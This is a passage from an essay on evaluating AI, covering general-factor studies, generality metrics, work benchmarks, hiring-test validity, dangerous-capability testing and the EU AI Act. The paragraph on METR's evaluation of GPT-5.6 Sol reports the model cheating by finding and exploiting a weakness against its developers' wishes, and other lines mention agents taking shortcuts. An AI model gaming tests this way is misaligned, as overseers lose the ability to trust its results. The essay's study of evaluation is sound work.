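Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, examined how the general factor changed over time. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. He then split the models into three periods and used four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next seven, and 64% for four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. This decline may mean that models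 are becoming more specialised. But four models can produce at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. Krakauer says the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

He lists other reasons why models' scores might rise together. Developers train on overlapping text from the internet, so their models may share knowledge and gaps without sharing any general ability. Developers also work to improve their results on known benchmarks, while the designers of new benchmarks know what current models can do. Human test-takers don't normally have this relationship with the people who write their tests.

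In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor also had a correlation of 0.54 with model size, measured by the number of *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor often just stands in for size. In his alternative model, size influences several separate abilities, and those abilities determine the test scores, apart from some measurement error. When he fitted it to results from a public leaderboard, the dominant factor disappeared. The new model also predicted scores on unseen tasks more accurately than an existing method that extracts abilities from benchmark scores without separating out size. An evaluator can therefore use hidden abilities to make predictions without assuming that one main ability underlies all the scores.

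Epoch AI describes two explanations for the general dimension that closely resemble Spearman's and Thomson's. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs success at very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Hotels with comfortable beds often serve good breakfasts for a similar reason. The owner has spent money on both, but better beds wouldn't improve the breakfast.

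Epoch takes the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. If that is right, a general score should predict success best at jobs that developers have already worked on. It would be a poorer guide to unusual jobs, where a buyer most needs one. Epoch suggests testing this with a benchmark that measures something unusual and hasn't leaked into the training data. But outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it.

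### Generality without intelligence

If nobody can tell whether the scores have a single cause, perhaps evaluators should stop looking for one. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that evaluation should focus on *generality*, meaning how broadly and reliably a system performs, and that the concept of intelligence adds nothing to evaluation. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: that we want systems that can do many tasks (*generality*), that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters (*stability*), and that intelligence is a real property that explains success (*realism*). They want to keep only generality.

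They define each assumption with a formula. Let f(M, t) be the performance of model M on task t, from 0 to 1, and let Q be a task distribution, which gives each task a weight. Then

- generality is the average of f(M, t) over tasks drawn from Q
- stability is a combined score over a fixed set of tasks S
- realism is the average over Q of g_t(I(M)), where I(M) is a list of numbers describing the model's hidden abilities, and g_t turns those numbers into its performance on task t.

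Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The generality engineer trains a robot on all three sports, and it adapts well to each. The stability engineer assumes that only handball and badminton matter, so the robot fails at polo. The realism engineer tries to give a robot "athletic intelligence", but the three sports place incompatible demands on its design, and no finite list of abilities can serve them all. Dhar and colleagues conclude that a designer can pursue generality without assuming stability or realism.

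The conclusion about independence seems right, but the contest between the engineers is unfair. The generality engineer knows all three sports in advance, while the stability engineer has left one out. The generality engineer's robot succeeded because it was trained on all three sports, and it might fail just as badly if the organisers added ice hockey.

The claim about realism also conflicts with the definition. Suppose a robot scores 0.9 in handball, 0.5 in badminton and 0.1 in polo. Let I(M) be the list (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), and let the function for each sport pick out the matching number. This finite list reproduces the robot's performance exactly, so the robot meets the definition of having a hidden ability. Any other robot would meet it in the same way, including one that can't move.

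The definition is too easy to satisfy, so a defender of realism would need a stricter one. It could require, for instance, that the list be much shorter than the number of tasks and contain the same functions for every model. Realism would then be a substantial claim, since three numbers that predicted scores on 300 tasks would save an evaluator a lot of testing. The factor studies test a similar claim.

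Dropping realism doesn't remove the need to choose tasks either. Changing the weights on the tasks can reverse a ranking, just as changing the reference machine can in Legg and Hutter's measure. The robot's generality is 0.6 if handball gets half the weight and the other sports get a quarter each, but 0.4 if polo gets half. A rival that performs at 0.5 in every sport scores 0.5 under any weights. Dhar and colleagues ask evaluators to specify a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but evaluators still have to decide what the sample should represent. For a sports club, it might be the matches on next season's calendar.

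They also recognise that an average hides how a system fails. One system may fail only on the easiest tasks and another only on the hardest, with the same average. They therefore plot success against difficulty. If ψ(h) is the success rate on tasks of difficulty *h*, and h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves, the squared *spread* is

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

and the generality score is Γ = 1/S. A small spread is meant to show that a system succeeds on easier tasks and then declines cleanly.

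Consider an agent that solves everything up to difficulty H and nothing beyond it. Its average is H/2, and the integral from 0 to H gives S² = H³/12. As the agent improves, H rises, the spread grows and the generality score falls. In this table, capability is the area under the success curve:

| Agent | Capability | S² | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.22 |
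| Solves everything up to difficulty 4 | 4 | 5.33 | 0.43 |
| Solves half of the tasks at every level up to 4 | 2 | 2.67 | 0.61 |
| Solves half of the tasks at every level up to 8 | 4 | 21.33 | 0.22 |

The agent that solves everything up to difficulty 4 can do everything the agent in the first row can and more, yet its Γ is about a third as high. It also scores below the agent that fails half the time on the same tasks. Γ ranks agents sensibly only when their capabilities are equal. For example, the agents in the second and fourth rows both have a capability of 4, and the one with the clean decline scores higher. An evaluator who uses Γ must therefore report capability with it. It would be better to measure the spread, or how gradually success falls as difficulty rises. An agent that goes from always succeeding to always failing at a single difficulty would then have no spread, whatever that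 difficulty was.

Dhar and colleagues' case for testing many tasks is more useful, but it needs a correction. They say that testing on *n* tasks, with *m* questions in each, reduces the error of the average by a factor of √n, so that more questions and more tasks help equally. But if a model's true success rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, four randomly chosen tasks leave an error of about 10 points, even with a million questions in each, and 25 tasks leave an error of 4 points. Their derivation includes a term for this error, which shrinks only as the number of tasks grows, but their final formula leaves it out. A buyer with many different jobs should generally prefer a few questions about each job to many questions about one.

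Finally, they compare benchmarks. In their charts, models that do better on ARC-AGI don't necessarily do better on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Results are also uneven on elementary science questions, programming questions, and picking out names and other items in text. This is good evidence against treating ARC-AGI as a measure of everything, but weaker evidence against general scores, because ARC-AGI is one kind of puzzle, while Epoch's index combines dozens of benchmarks. LMArena is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, since voters may prefer a well-written wrong answer.

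### Predicting success on new questions

An evaluator can also test prediction directly, by forecasting which new questions a model will get right. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) introduces a method for this called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes how it works. The evaluator uses a written guide to rate how much of each ability and kind of knowledge a question demands, on scales that are the same for every benchmark. The evaluator then runs a model on a large set of rated questions and trains a second program, an *assessor*, on how the model's success depends on those demands. Given the ratings of a new question, the assessor estimates the chance that the model will answer it correctly.

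A profile that rates models separately on each kind of demand can show which one suits a particular job when a single average can't. For example, suppose model P can usually handle reasoning up to level 4 and knowledge up to level 2, and model Q the reverse, so both have a general score of 3. P suits a scheduling problem that needs level 3 reasoning and level 1 knowledge, while Q may suit a question about a rare disease.

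Zhou and colleagues rated about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales and tested 15 language models. Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, reported that predictions of whether a model would answer correctly were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. How good that is depends on how often the model succeeds. If it answers 80% of questions correctly, somebody who always predicts success will be right 80% of the time, so 88% accuracy means 12 mistakes per hundred predictions instead of 20. That is a real improvement, but smaller than a reader might expect from the 88% figure. The questions also come from benchmarks with definite answers, and a week of work on somebody's accounts can go wrong in many more ways.

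### Results on paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, was designed to be closer to ordinary employment. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The model has to produce a deliverable, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which other professionals compare with a human expert's version without knowing which is which. OpenAI released 220 of the tasks publicly.

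In the first results, from September 2025, graders judged the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to be as good as the expert's or better in just under half of cases, compared with about 40% for GPT-5. Epoch's index, however, ranked GPT-5 above every earlier model, including Claude Opus 4.1. The difference fits Epoch's second component, on which Claude models had done well and GPT-5 badly. A buyer who relied on the general index would therefore have chosen the worse of these two models for this kind of office work, at least as these graders judged it. OpenAI reported about 71% for its own GPT-5.2 that December, which matches the broader pattern that newer models with higher index scores do better.

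GDPval tests models on samples of work, not on their performance in a job. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when given more context about a task, but employees often have to find that context themselves. A grader's preference for one report over another doesn't show whether a client who relied on the preferred report would make a good decision.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on longer jobs. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, video and product design. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, compared with 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-5.

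These percentages correspond to six, five and four projects out of 240. A difference of one or two projects could easily be luck, so we can't tell from these results whether Epoch's index ranks the systems correctly for freelance work. But the results do show that a general score is a poor guide to how often a system will succeed. GPT-5 scored 57% on the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues chose, matched or beat experts on about 40% of the GDPval tasks, and completed fewer than 2% of the freelance projects. A general score could still correlate perfectly with success at a job where every system usually fails, as long as the higher-scoring systems fail less often. Developers have since released much stronger models, so none of these figures describes what AI can do now.

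### What employers have learned from tests of applicants

Employers have faced the same choice for about a century. They can give applicants a test of general mental ability or a *work sample*, in which the applicant does part of the job, such as repairing an engine. In a 1998 review of 85 years of research, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated that the correlation with job performance was 0.51 for general mental ability tests and 0.54 for work samples. Most of the underlying studies measured performance by supervisors' ratings. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues revised the estimates to 0.31 and 0.33.

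To see what these numbers mean, take two applicants at random and predict that the one with the higher score will do the job better. If scores and job performance both follow bell-shaped distributions in the usual way, the chance of being right is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where *r* is the validity and the angle is in radians:

| Method | 1998 validity | Chance of being right | 2022 validity | Chance of being right |
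|---|---|---|---|---|
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 67% | 0.31 | 60% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 68% | 0.33 | 61% |

Even on the higher estimates, the test picks the wrong applicant about one time in three.

The revision is mostly about *range restriction*. An employer can compare test scores with performance only for the people it hired. If it used the test to hire them, they all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores makes a correlation look weaker. Height would seem to matter little in basketball if you studied only professional players, who are nearly all tall. Researchers therefore correct the observed correlation. If *u* is the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired, the usual correction is

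corrected r = u × r / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

If the correlation among employees is 0.25, and the standard deviation is 15 for applicants and 10 for employees, then *u* is 1.5 and the corrected correlation is about 0.36.

Now suppose the employer had never used the test for hiring and gave it to its existing staff as an experiment. The test hadn't screened anyone out, so there may be little restriction to correct for. Many validity studies worked this way. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had taken correction factors from studies in which employers did select people by their scores, and applied them to all the others. In the example, that would turn a true value close to 0.25 into 0.36. They recommended leaving out the correction unless there is good evidence of how much restriction occurred.

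The same problem affects comparisons between AI models. A buyer who considers only the five leading models sees a narrow range of general scores, so differences between those scores will predict little, even if the correlation across all models is high. The uncorrected correlation is the relevant one for this buyer, because a correlation corrected for the narrow range measures how well the index separates a leading model from one released three years ago, which the buyer doesn't need to know.

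The hiring evidence gives some support to both kinds of measure. A general test not tied to any particular job predicts performance about as well as a sample of the job itself. Schmidt and Hunter estimated that using both would predict performance better than either alone, raising the validity to 0.63, although that figure relies on the same corrections as their other estimates.

But the comparison with AI is weaker in several respects. Schmidt and Hunter thought that general ability predicts performance largely because people who have more of it learn their jobs faster. Many language models don't keep learning after a company starts to use them, so they can't benefit from faster learning on the job. For a robot that does learn on the ward, a measure like Chollet's, of how efficiently a system acquires skills, could be a much better predictor. As Chollet warned, developers can also use training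 data to raise a system's skill at a general test, and they can do this on a scale that no applicant could match by practising.

Work samples are also much easier to get from software than from job applicants, who can't all be asked to work through 500 insurance claims before an interview. An employer can give five models 500 of last year's claims in an afternoon, compare their decisions with its staff's, and have an experienced colleague check the disagreements.

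## How designers and regulators choose a measure

People measure a system to make a decision, and a measure helps them only if different results would lead to different decisions. An insurer that tests five models on last year's claims learns which would have handled those claims best. An engineer learns little from the same test about how to improve the other four, and a regulator learns nothing about what the best model could help a fraudster do.

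### Closed and open problems

A designer first has to decide whether the job needs an intelligent system, and NIST's 2000 white paper offers a rule for this. In a *closed* problem, the assignment is clear and the user can state every requirement in measurable variables. An intelligent system would be "excessive", and the designer should use a simple programmed device. In an *open* problem, the assignment isn't fully clear, some of the variables emerge only once the system is running, and the system has to learn many of its rules of action as it works. Keeping one room between 20 and 22 °C is a closed problem, while keeping hotel guests comfortable is an open one because nobody can list everything comfort depends on.

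The rule works better as advice about measuring systems than about building them. It is too simple as advice about building because a completely specified problem can still be very hard to solve. The rules of Go fit on a page and leave no doubt about who has won, yet nobody managed to write a champion-level Go program by hand. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016, had to learn from human games and from playing against itself. But its designers could judge it by how often it won, and a planning-horizon score would have added nothing to that assessment.

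In an open problem, designers can't test every situation, so they need some idea of why a system succeeds or fails. Measures of ability can help, as long as designers check them against the job. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) describes an experiment with a swarm of robots that handled boxes in a logistics scenario. The researchers varied the robots' information about the boxes (the right quadrant or the exact location) and about their own faults (that something was wrong or what was wrong). The robots with the most information of both kinds were not the most efficient, so a designer who maximised a score for awareness would have built a less efficient swarm. This is a single scenario, but two levels of each kind of information give only four combinations, so a designer can test them all on the job.

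Sometimes the best way to improve a robot is to change its body rather than its intelligence. NIST's white paper points out that a well-designed body reduces what the controller has to do. The hospital robot that got stuck in doorways 120 times in a month may need better navigation software or a narrower chassis. Narrowing the chassis would not change a score for the software, but it might reduce the number of rescues by nurses to zero.

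### Testing tasks or testing abilities

In *AI Evaluation* (2014), and again in the 2017 journal version, Hernández-Orallo proposed that evaluators should test specialised systems on tasks and general systems on abilities. He based this rule on two definitions of AI. Marvin Minsky described the field as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them, and on that view the evaluator only has to check that the machine does them well. John McCarthy described it as making intelligent machines. Such a machine should solve problems it has never faced, so testing it on familiar tasks cannot show whether it is any good.

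Meertens and colleagues object that real systems don't fit this division neatly. Many specialised systems work in changing environments, among people and other machines, and need more general abilities to do even their one job. A delivery robot has a single task, but it has to deal with parked beds, wet floors and visitors who don't step aside. They accept that task tests are enough for some tightly controlled settings, but argue against assuming this for every specialised system. This matters especially when the evaluation is meant to inform oversight, because an overseer needs to know how the system behaves when things go wrong.

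One successful trip to the ward is poor evidence that a robot can find its way around. Meertens and colleagues recommend running a set of tests that vary the lighting, obstacles and layout, and separately recording how consistent the robot is, how well it copes with disturbances and how well it does in new conditions.

A defender of Hernández-Orallo's rule could reply that every test in that set is a task. If corridors fill up at visiting time, crowded corridors belong in the task distribution, and a task test that leaves them out is a bad test. This reply works only for changes that somebody can list. When a change is unforeseen, the evaluator has to hope that a robot that coped with ten kinds of disturbance will cope with an eleventh. Hernández-Orallo himself allows a gradual scale, on which classes of tasks run from specific to general. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much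 of a job's variation an evaluator can write down in advance, or, in NIST's terms, how open the problem is.

A system can also have the knowledge a new task needs and still be unable to use it. In NIST's white paper, B. Chandrasekaran gives the example of a visual system that treats parts of a scene moving at similar speeds as one object. People have such a system, but they normally can't use that knowledge when they reason about something else. Similarly, a delivery robot might slow down near beds while making deliveries but fail to do so when a nurse asks it to guide a visitor. To detect this, an evaluator has to test whether the system can use the same knowledge for a different goal.

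### A specialist against a generalist

A buyer can work out how much adaptability is worth. Suppose a specialist system scores 0.95 on the assigned task, but would score only 0.20 if the task changed. A generalist scores 0.85 on the assigned task and 0.70 on the changed one. If *p* is the chance of a change, their expected scores are

specialist: 0.95 × (1 − p) + 0.20 × p = 0.95 − 0.75p

generalist: 0.85 × (1 − p) + 0.70 × p = 0.85 − 0.15p

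The two have the same expected score, 0.825, when 0.10 = 0.60p, which means the chance of a change is one in six. If the chance is higher than that, the generalist is the better choice. The threshold is this low because the specialist scores only 0.10 higher than the generalist if the task stays the same, but 0.50 lower if it changes.

Hernández-Orallo's term for this weighted average is average-case performance. He also defines worst-case performance, the lowest expected result on any of the problems, and best-case performance, the highest. The generalist scores higher on the worst case, 0.70 to 0.20, and the specialist scores higher on the best case, 0.95 to 0.85. These scores don't depend on how likely a change is. A hospital that could not survive a month in which four out of five deliveries failed might reasonably use the worst case and buy the generalist, even if a change was very unlikely.

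The threshold of one in six applies when any change comes at the start of the contract and the buyer cannot replace the system. A change halfway through would affect only half of the work, so the threshold would double to one in three. The threshold also depends on the price of switching. Suppose that perfect success is worth £100,000 and that, if the task changes at the start, the buyer can replace the specialist with the generalist for £10,000. A buyer who chose the specialist would then end up with £60,000 after a change instead of £20,000, and should start with the specialist unless the chance of a change is above one in two.

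General-purpose designs may also cost more to run. Meertens and colleagues note that they tend to use more energy, even on narrow tasks, and are harder to explain and monitor. If the generalist costs an extra £5,000 on the same £100,000 job, and the buyer can't switch, the threshold rises from one in six to one in four.

### What a general score would have to reveal

The buyer in that example already knew how both systems would do after the change. More often, a buyer has results only for the present task, and a general score is a way to estimate the missing number. Let *x* be the generalist's unknown success rate on the changed task, and keep the specialist's at 0.20. The generalist is the better choice if

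x > 0.20 + 0.10 × (1 − p) / p

With a 50% chance of a change, *x* has to be above 0.30, and with a 20% chance, above 0.60. With a 10% chance, it would have to be above 1.10, which is impossible, so a buyer who expects the task to stay the same shouldn't pay anything for a general score.

When the answer could matter, its value depends on how reliable the score is. For example, the supposed generalist might be equally likely to be adaptable (*x* = 0.70) or not (*x* = 0.20). If the chance of a change is 20%, the specialist's expected score is 0.80. The other system's is 0.82 if it is adaptable and 0.72 if it isn't, for an average of 0.77, so without more information the buyer should choose the specialist. With a perfect test of adaptability, the buyer would learn half the time that the system is adaptable, and would then gain 0.02 by choosing it. The average gain is 0.01, or £1,000 on the £100,000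 job.

Now replace the perfect test with one that gives the right answer 80% of the time for both kinds of system. After a good result, there is an 80% chance that the system is adaptable, and its expected score is 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.80. That is exactly what the buyer expects from the specialist, so the test can't improve the choice and is worth nothing. The same calculation for other chances of a change gives these values:

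| Chance of a change | Value of a perfect test | Value of a test that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £0 | £0 |
| 20% | £1,000 | £0 |
| 30% | £3,500 | £2,000 |
| 50% | £2,500 | £0 |

The test is most valuable when the decision is close. At 50%, the buyer would choose the possibly adaptable system without the test, and a bad result from the unreliable test would only make that system and the specialist equally good choices.

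A buyer can also run a direct trial instead of relying on a general score. If the hospital expects to open a wing with heavier doors, it can borrow both robots for a week and measure their success with heavy doors. A general score is more useful than a trial only for changes that nobody can stage in advance, and even then it must predict well enough to move the buyer's estimate of *x* across the threshold. This is hard because test scores are only weakly linked to job performance, in people as well as in language models.

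### Comparing research methods

Researchers who compare two methods usually want to know which one to develop further, often for uses that nobody has thought of yet. They therefore need a broad sample of tasks rather than one customer's job. Hernández-Orallo warns that research teams often choose the problems on which they test their own methods, so an apparent average can be closer to a best case. Sampling the problems from a distribution defined beforehand avoids this. The scores also have to be on comparable scales. If one problem gives up to 1 point and another up to 10,000, the second will almost entirely determine the average.

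The researchers also have to keep everything except the method the same, which is difficult when they don't agree on what they are testing. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that people use the word "agent" for a program that calls a software tool, one that pursues a goal over many steps, and one that adapts its behaviour over time. These programs need different tests. The paper describes one partial remedy, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2025. It runs agents on nine benchmarks through the same harness, accounts for differences in cost, and automatically checks the agents' logs for shortcuts. A shared harness can still lower the score of a model that works best with different software, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

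A measure that suits researchers may not suit buyers. Lassiter and Bent give a standard score for robot navigation, *success weighted by path length*:

SPL = (1/N) × Σ S × ℓ / max(d, ℓ)

N is the number of trips. For each trip, S is 1 if the robot reaches its goal and 0 if it doesn't, ℓ is the length of the shortest route, and *d* is the distance the robot actually travels. One navigation method might complete all ten trips by routes twice as long as necessary, which gives an SPL of 0.5. Another might complete only six, each by the shortest route, which gives an SPL of 0.6. A researcher interested in route planning would want to study the second method, but a hospital would prefer the first because it delivers all the medicines.

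### Testing for dangerous capabilities

People may give a language model goals that its developer didn't, such as helping a burglar or breaking into a power company's computers, and a system may come to pursue goals that nobody gave it. A high score on the developer's own tasks doesn't show how dangerous this would be. A model that is good at finding security holes for programmers to fix may be just as good at finding them for an intruder. Testers therefore set harmful tasks themselves, usually in a simulation, and see how far the system gets. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to assess before release whether a model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm".

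Such a test measures success at particular goals, not general intelligence. The testers choose the goals an attacker might have, and the public wants the model to fail at them. The results therefore need to be interpreted differently from those of a buyer's test. If a model succeeds at four harmful tasks 1%, 2%, 5% and 60% of the time, the average is 17%, but an attacker can choose the task where it succeeds 60% of the time. The relevant figure here is Hernández-Orallo's best case, which would overstate a product's performance in a buyer's test.

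Low success rates are less reassuring, too. A delivery robot that succeeded 5% of the time would be useless. An attacker who can let a model try 50 times, with a 5% chance each time, succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

if the attempts are independent and the failures don't alert anybody.

A model may also fail a test because the testers gave it poor tools or instructions, or because it didn't use all its ability, as happened with most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested on stacking blocks. A buyer gains nothing from ability that a model doesn't use. But someone assessing danger has to consider what the model would do with a more skilful or persistent user, so testers need to make a serious effort to get it to succeed.

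METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how the purpose of a test affects the scoring. A company that needs working software can count a run as a failure if the model cheated. People assessing danger shouldn't discard those runs, because finding and using a weakness in a computer system is a worrying ability, and the model did it although neither OpenAI nor METR wanted it to. They could reasonably score the exploit as a separate task, by how often the model found one and how long a skilled person would have needed. A general measure can also help when results on particular tasks are unreliable, as when METR used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores to judge this model.

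The danger an AI system poses also depends on more than its capability. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes a biological attack as a *risk chain*, which runs from a person's intention through an idea, data and a live organism to its release. At several of these steps, the attacker needs materials, equipment or skills that a computer can't supply. In a simplified chain of three steps, each with a 10% chance of success if the earlier ones have succeeded, the attack succeeds one time in 1,000. If an AI system raises the first step's chance to 50%, the attack succeeds one time in 200. A test of the first step alone would show the fivefold improvement but not the attack's overall chance of success, with or without the system. It also wouldn't show whether restricting the system is cheaper than strengthening another step,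 for example by screening orders for biological materials.

### Two standards in the EU AI Act

Lawmakers have to choose a standard for systems they have never seen. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies one standard to systems with a specific purpose and another to models without one. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current definitions.

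Article 3(18) defines a system's performance as its ability "to achieve its intended purpose", which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions. The provider is the party that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. This definition of performance comes very close to the claim that only the developer's goal counts. It is better than a definition based on private intentions, because the law bases the purpose on the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A company that advertised its delivery robot for every ward would find it hard to argue later that it had meant only wards with wide doors.

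But good performance in this sense isn't enough for a *high-risk* system, such as one that screens job applicants. Article 9 requires the provider to consider the risks of both the intended use and *reasonably foreseeable misuse*. Article 3(13) defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. If nurses are likely to hang bags over a robot's sensors, the provider can't ignore that just because the manual forbids it. As Wang and colleagues note, a deployer who changes a system's purpose can legally become its provider under Article 25, and so take on the provider's responsibilities.

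The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) ban the sale of systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without consent. The ban covers systems intended for this, and also systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such images if the provider hasn't taken adequate measures to prevent it. A system can therefore be illegal to sell even when it does what its provider intended.

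The amended definition of a *safety component* combines purpose and effect in a similar way. Software that stops a hospital robot before it hits somebody is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injuries. Software that only finds the fastest route doesn't have that purpose, but still counts if its failure would endanger people.

None of this works well for a model whose provider leaves others to decide its purpose. Article 3(63) instead defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition doesn't list or weight the tasks, so it doesn't specify how wide the range must be. Models that carry *systemic risk* face extra duties. Under Article 51, that category includes models with high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those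 of the most advanced models. This standard is relative, so an unchanged model could in principle fall below it as its rivals improve.

Article 51 also provides a shortcut. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ *floating-point operations*, the basic steps of arithmetic that a computer carries out. For most language models, engineers estimate this number as

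training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the words and parts of words in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and is just under the line. With 20 trillion tokens, it takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ and is over it. The two models would probably be hard to tell apart in use.

Compute is useful as a measure because a provider can calculate it before anyone has tested the model, and can't lower it by training the model to do badly on a test. The Act also allows exceptions to the compute threshold. Under Article 52, a provider can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't present systemic risks, and the European Commission can designate models below it. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, so the threshold mostly determines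 which providers have to do the more expensive testing.

The EU published the amendments on 24 July 2026, and they took effect three days later. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, they didn't change the general application date. They did postpone the high-risk rules:

| Rules | Place in the Act | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and the original bans | Articles 1 to 5 | 2 February 2025 |
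| Duties for general-purpose models | Articles 51 to 56 | 2 August 2025 |
| Provisions without a date of their own | Article 113 | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material | Article 5(1)(ba) and (bb) | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Article 6(2) and Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Article 6(1) and Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

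Systems already in use before the high-risk rules apply are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendments also move machinery to a part of Annex I where few of the Act's requirements apply directly. A hospital delivery robot would therefore meet equivalent requirements mainly under the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add these requirements to that law by 2 August 2028.

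### Rules for uses or rules for models

Wang and colleagues think regulators should generally make rules for uses of AI rather than for models. Part of their argument is about evaluation. An evaluation of a hiring system has a clear *target*, because the system was built to predict something specific, and a definite *scope*, because the system receives only job applications. It is also *reproducible*, because another evaluator with the same applications and measures should get the same result.

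They argue that evaluations of general-purpose models lack all three. Training a model to predict missing words doesn't give it a specific job to be scored on, so evaluators test broad capabilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that don't resemble what people use the model for. Its possible uses have no clear limit, and prompts and further training can make it behave very differently on what seems to be the same task. Evaluating a model by itself leaves out the users, the organisation and the surrounding software, all of which affect whether anyone is harmed.

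The objection about reproducibility is the weakest as stated. Two laboratories that run the same version of a model on the same questions, with the same harness and enough repetitions, should get similar results. But they can't assume the result will hold with another harness, with another prompt or after further training. The evaluation has a clear target and scope again once the evaluator picks a use. For example, a lawyer can check whether a model can draft a sound tenancy agreement. This supports Wang and colleagues' main conclusion, since the evaluation problem is much smaller for a regulator who asks about one use at a time.

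Different uses also carry different risks. The same model might write children's stories with unsuitable content, legal documents that expose a client's secrets, and code with security holes. A rule for the whole model has to ignore these differences, so regulators can only use properties that all the uses share, such as the model's size or training compute. Wang and colleagues consider these poor proxies for harm. A compute threshold could cover a harmless climate model and miss a small program that spreads misinformation.

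It also gives developers a reason to get around the rule without reducing the danger. Wang and colleagues compare this with EU legislation on genetically modified crops, which covered plants altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and obtained crops with similar commercial advantages. Some of those crops may be at least as risky as the ones the legislation covered.

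The case for model-level rules is strongest when the user wouldn't obey a rule about use. A regulator can find and fine a company that screens applicants, but someone who wants to make a biological weapon would ignore the rule, and a fine afterwards wouldn't undo the harm. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and they can restrict a model before releasing it. Wang and colleagues accept this argument and compare it with nuclear safety, where regulators control materials and facilities instead of waiting for an accident. They would allow rules based on technical properties if a rule about uses is impractical, if the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits of the rule outweigh its drawbacks.

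Hiring doesn't meet the requirement that a rule about uses be impractical, because regulators can apply discrimination law to whoever does the hiring. Help with biological weapons much more plausibly meets all the requirements. The criticism of S.B. 1047 that a test before release can't capture how people will use a model is therefore weaker for this kind of harm. The test can't predict how often an attack will happen, but it can show whether a model gives an attacker help that wasn't available before. Such help is a reason to restrict the model even if nobody knows who the attacker will be.

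Even a justified threshold goes out of date. If better training methods halved the compute needed for a given level of capability every year, matching a model that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take a quarter as many in 2026, putting the new model below the EU's threshold. Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold. But to set a new one, the Commission would have to test what models of different sizes can do, and measuring compute was supposed to make those tests unnecessary.
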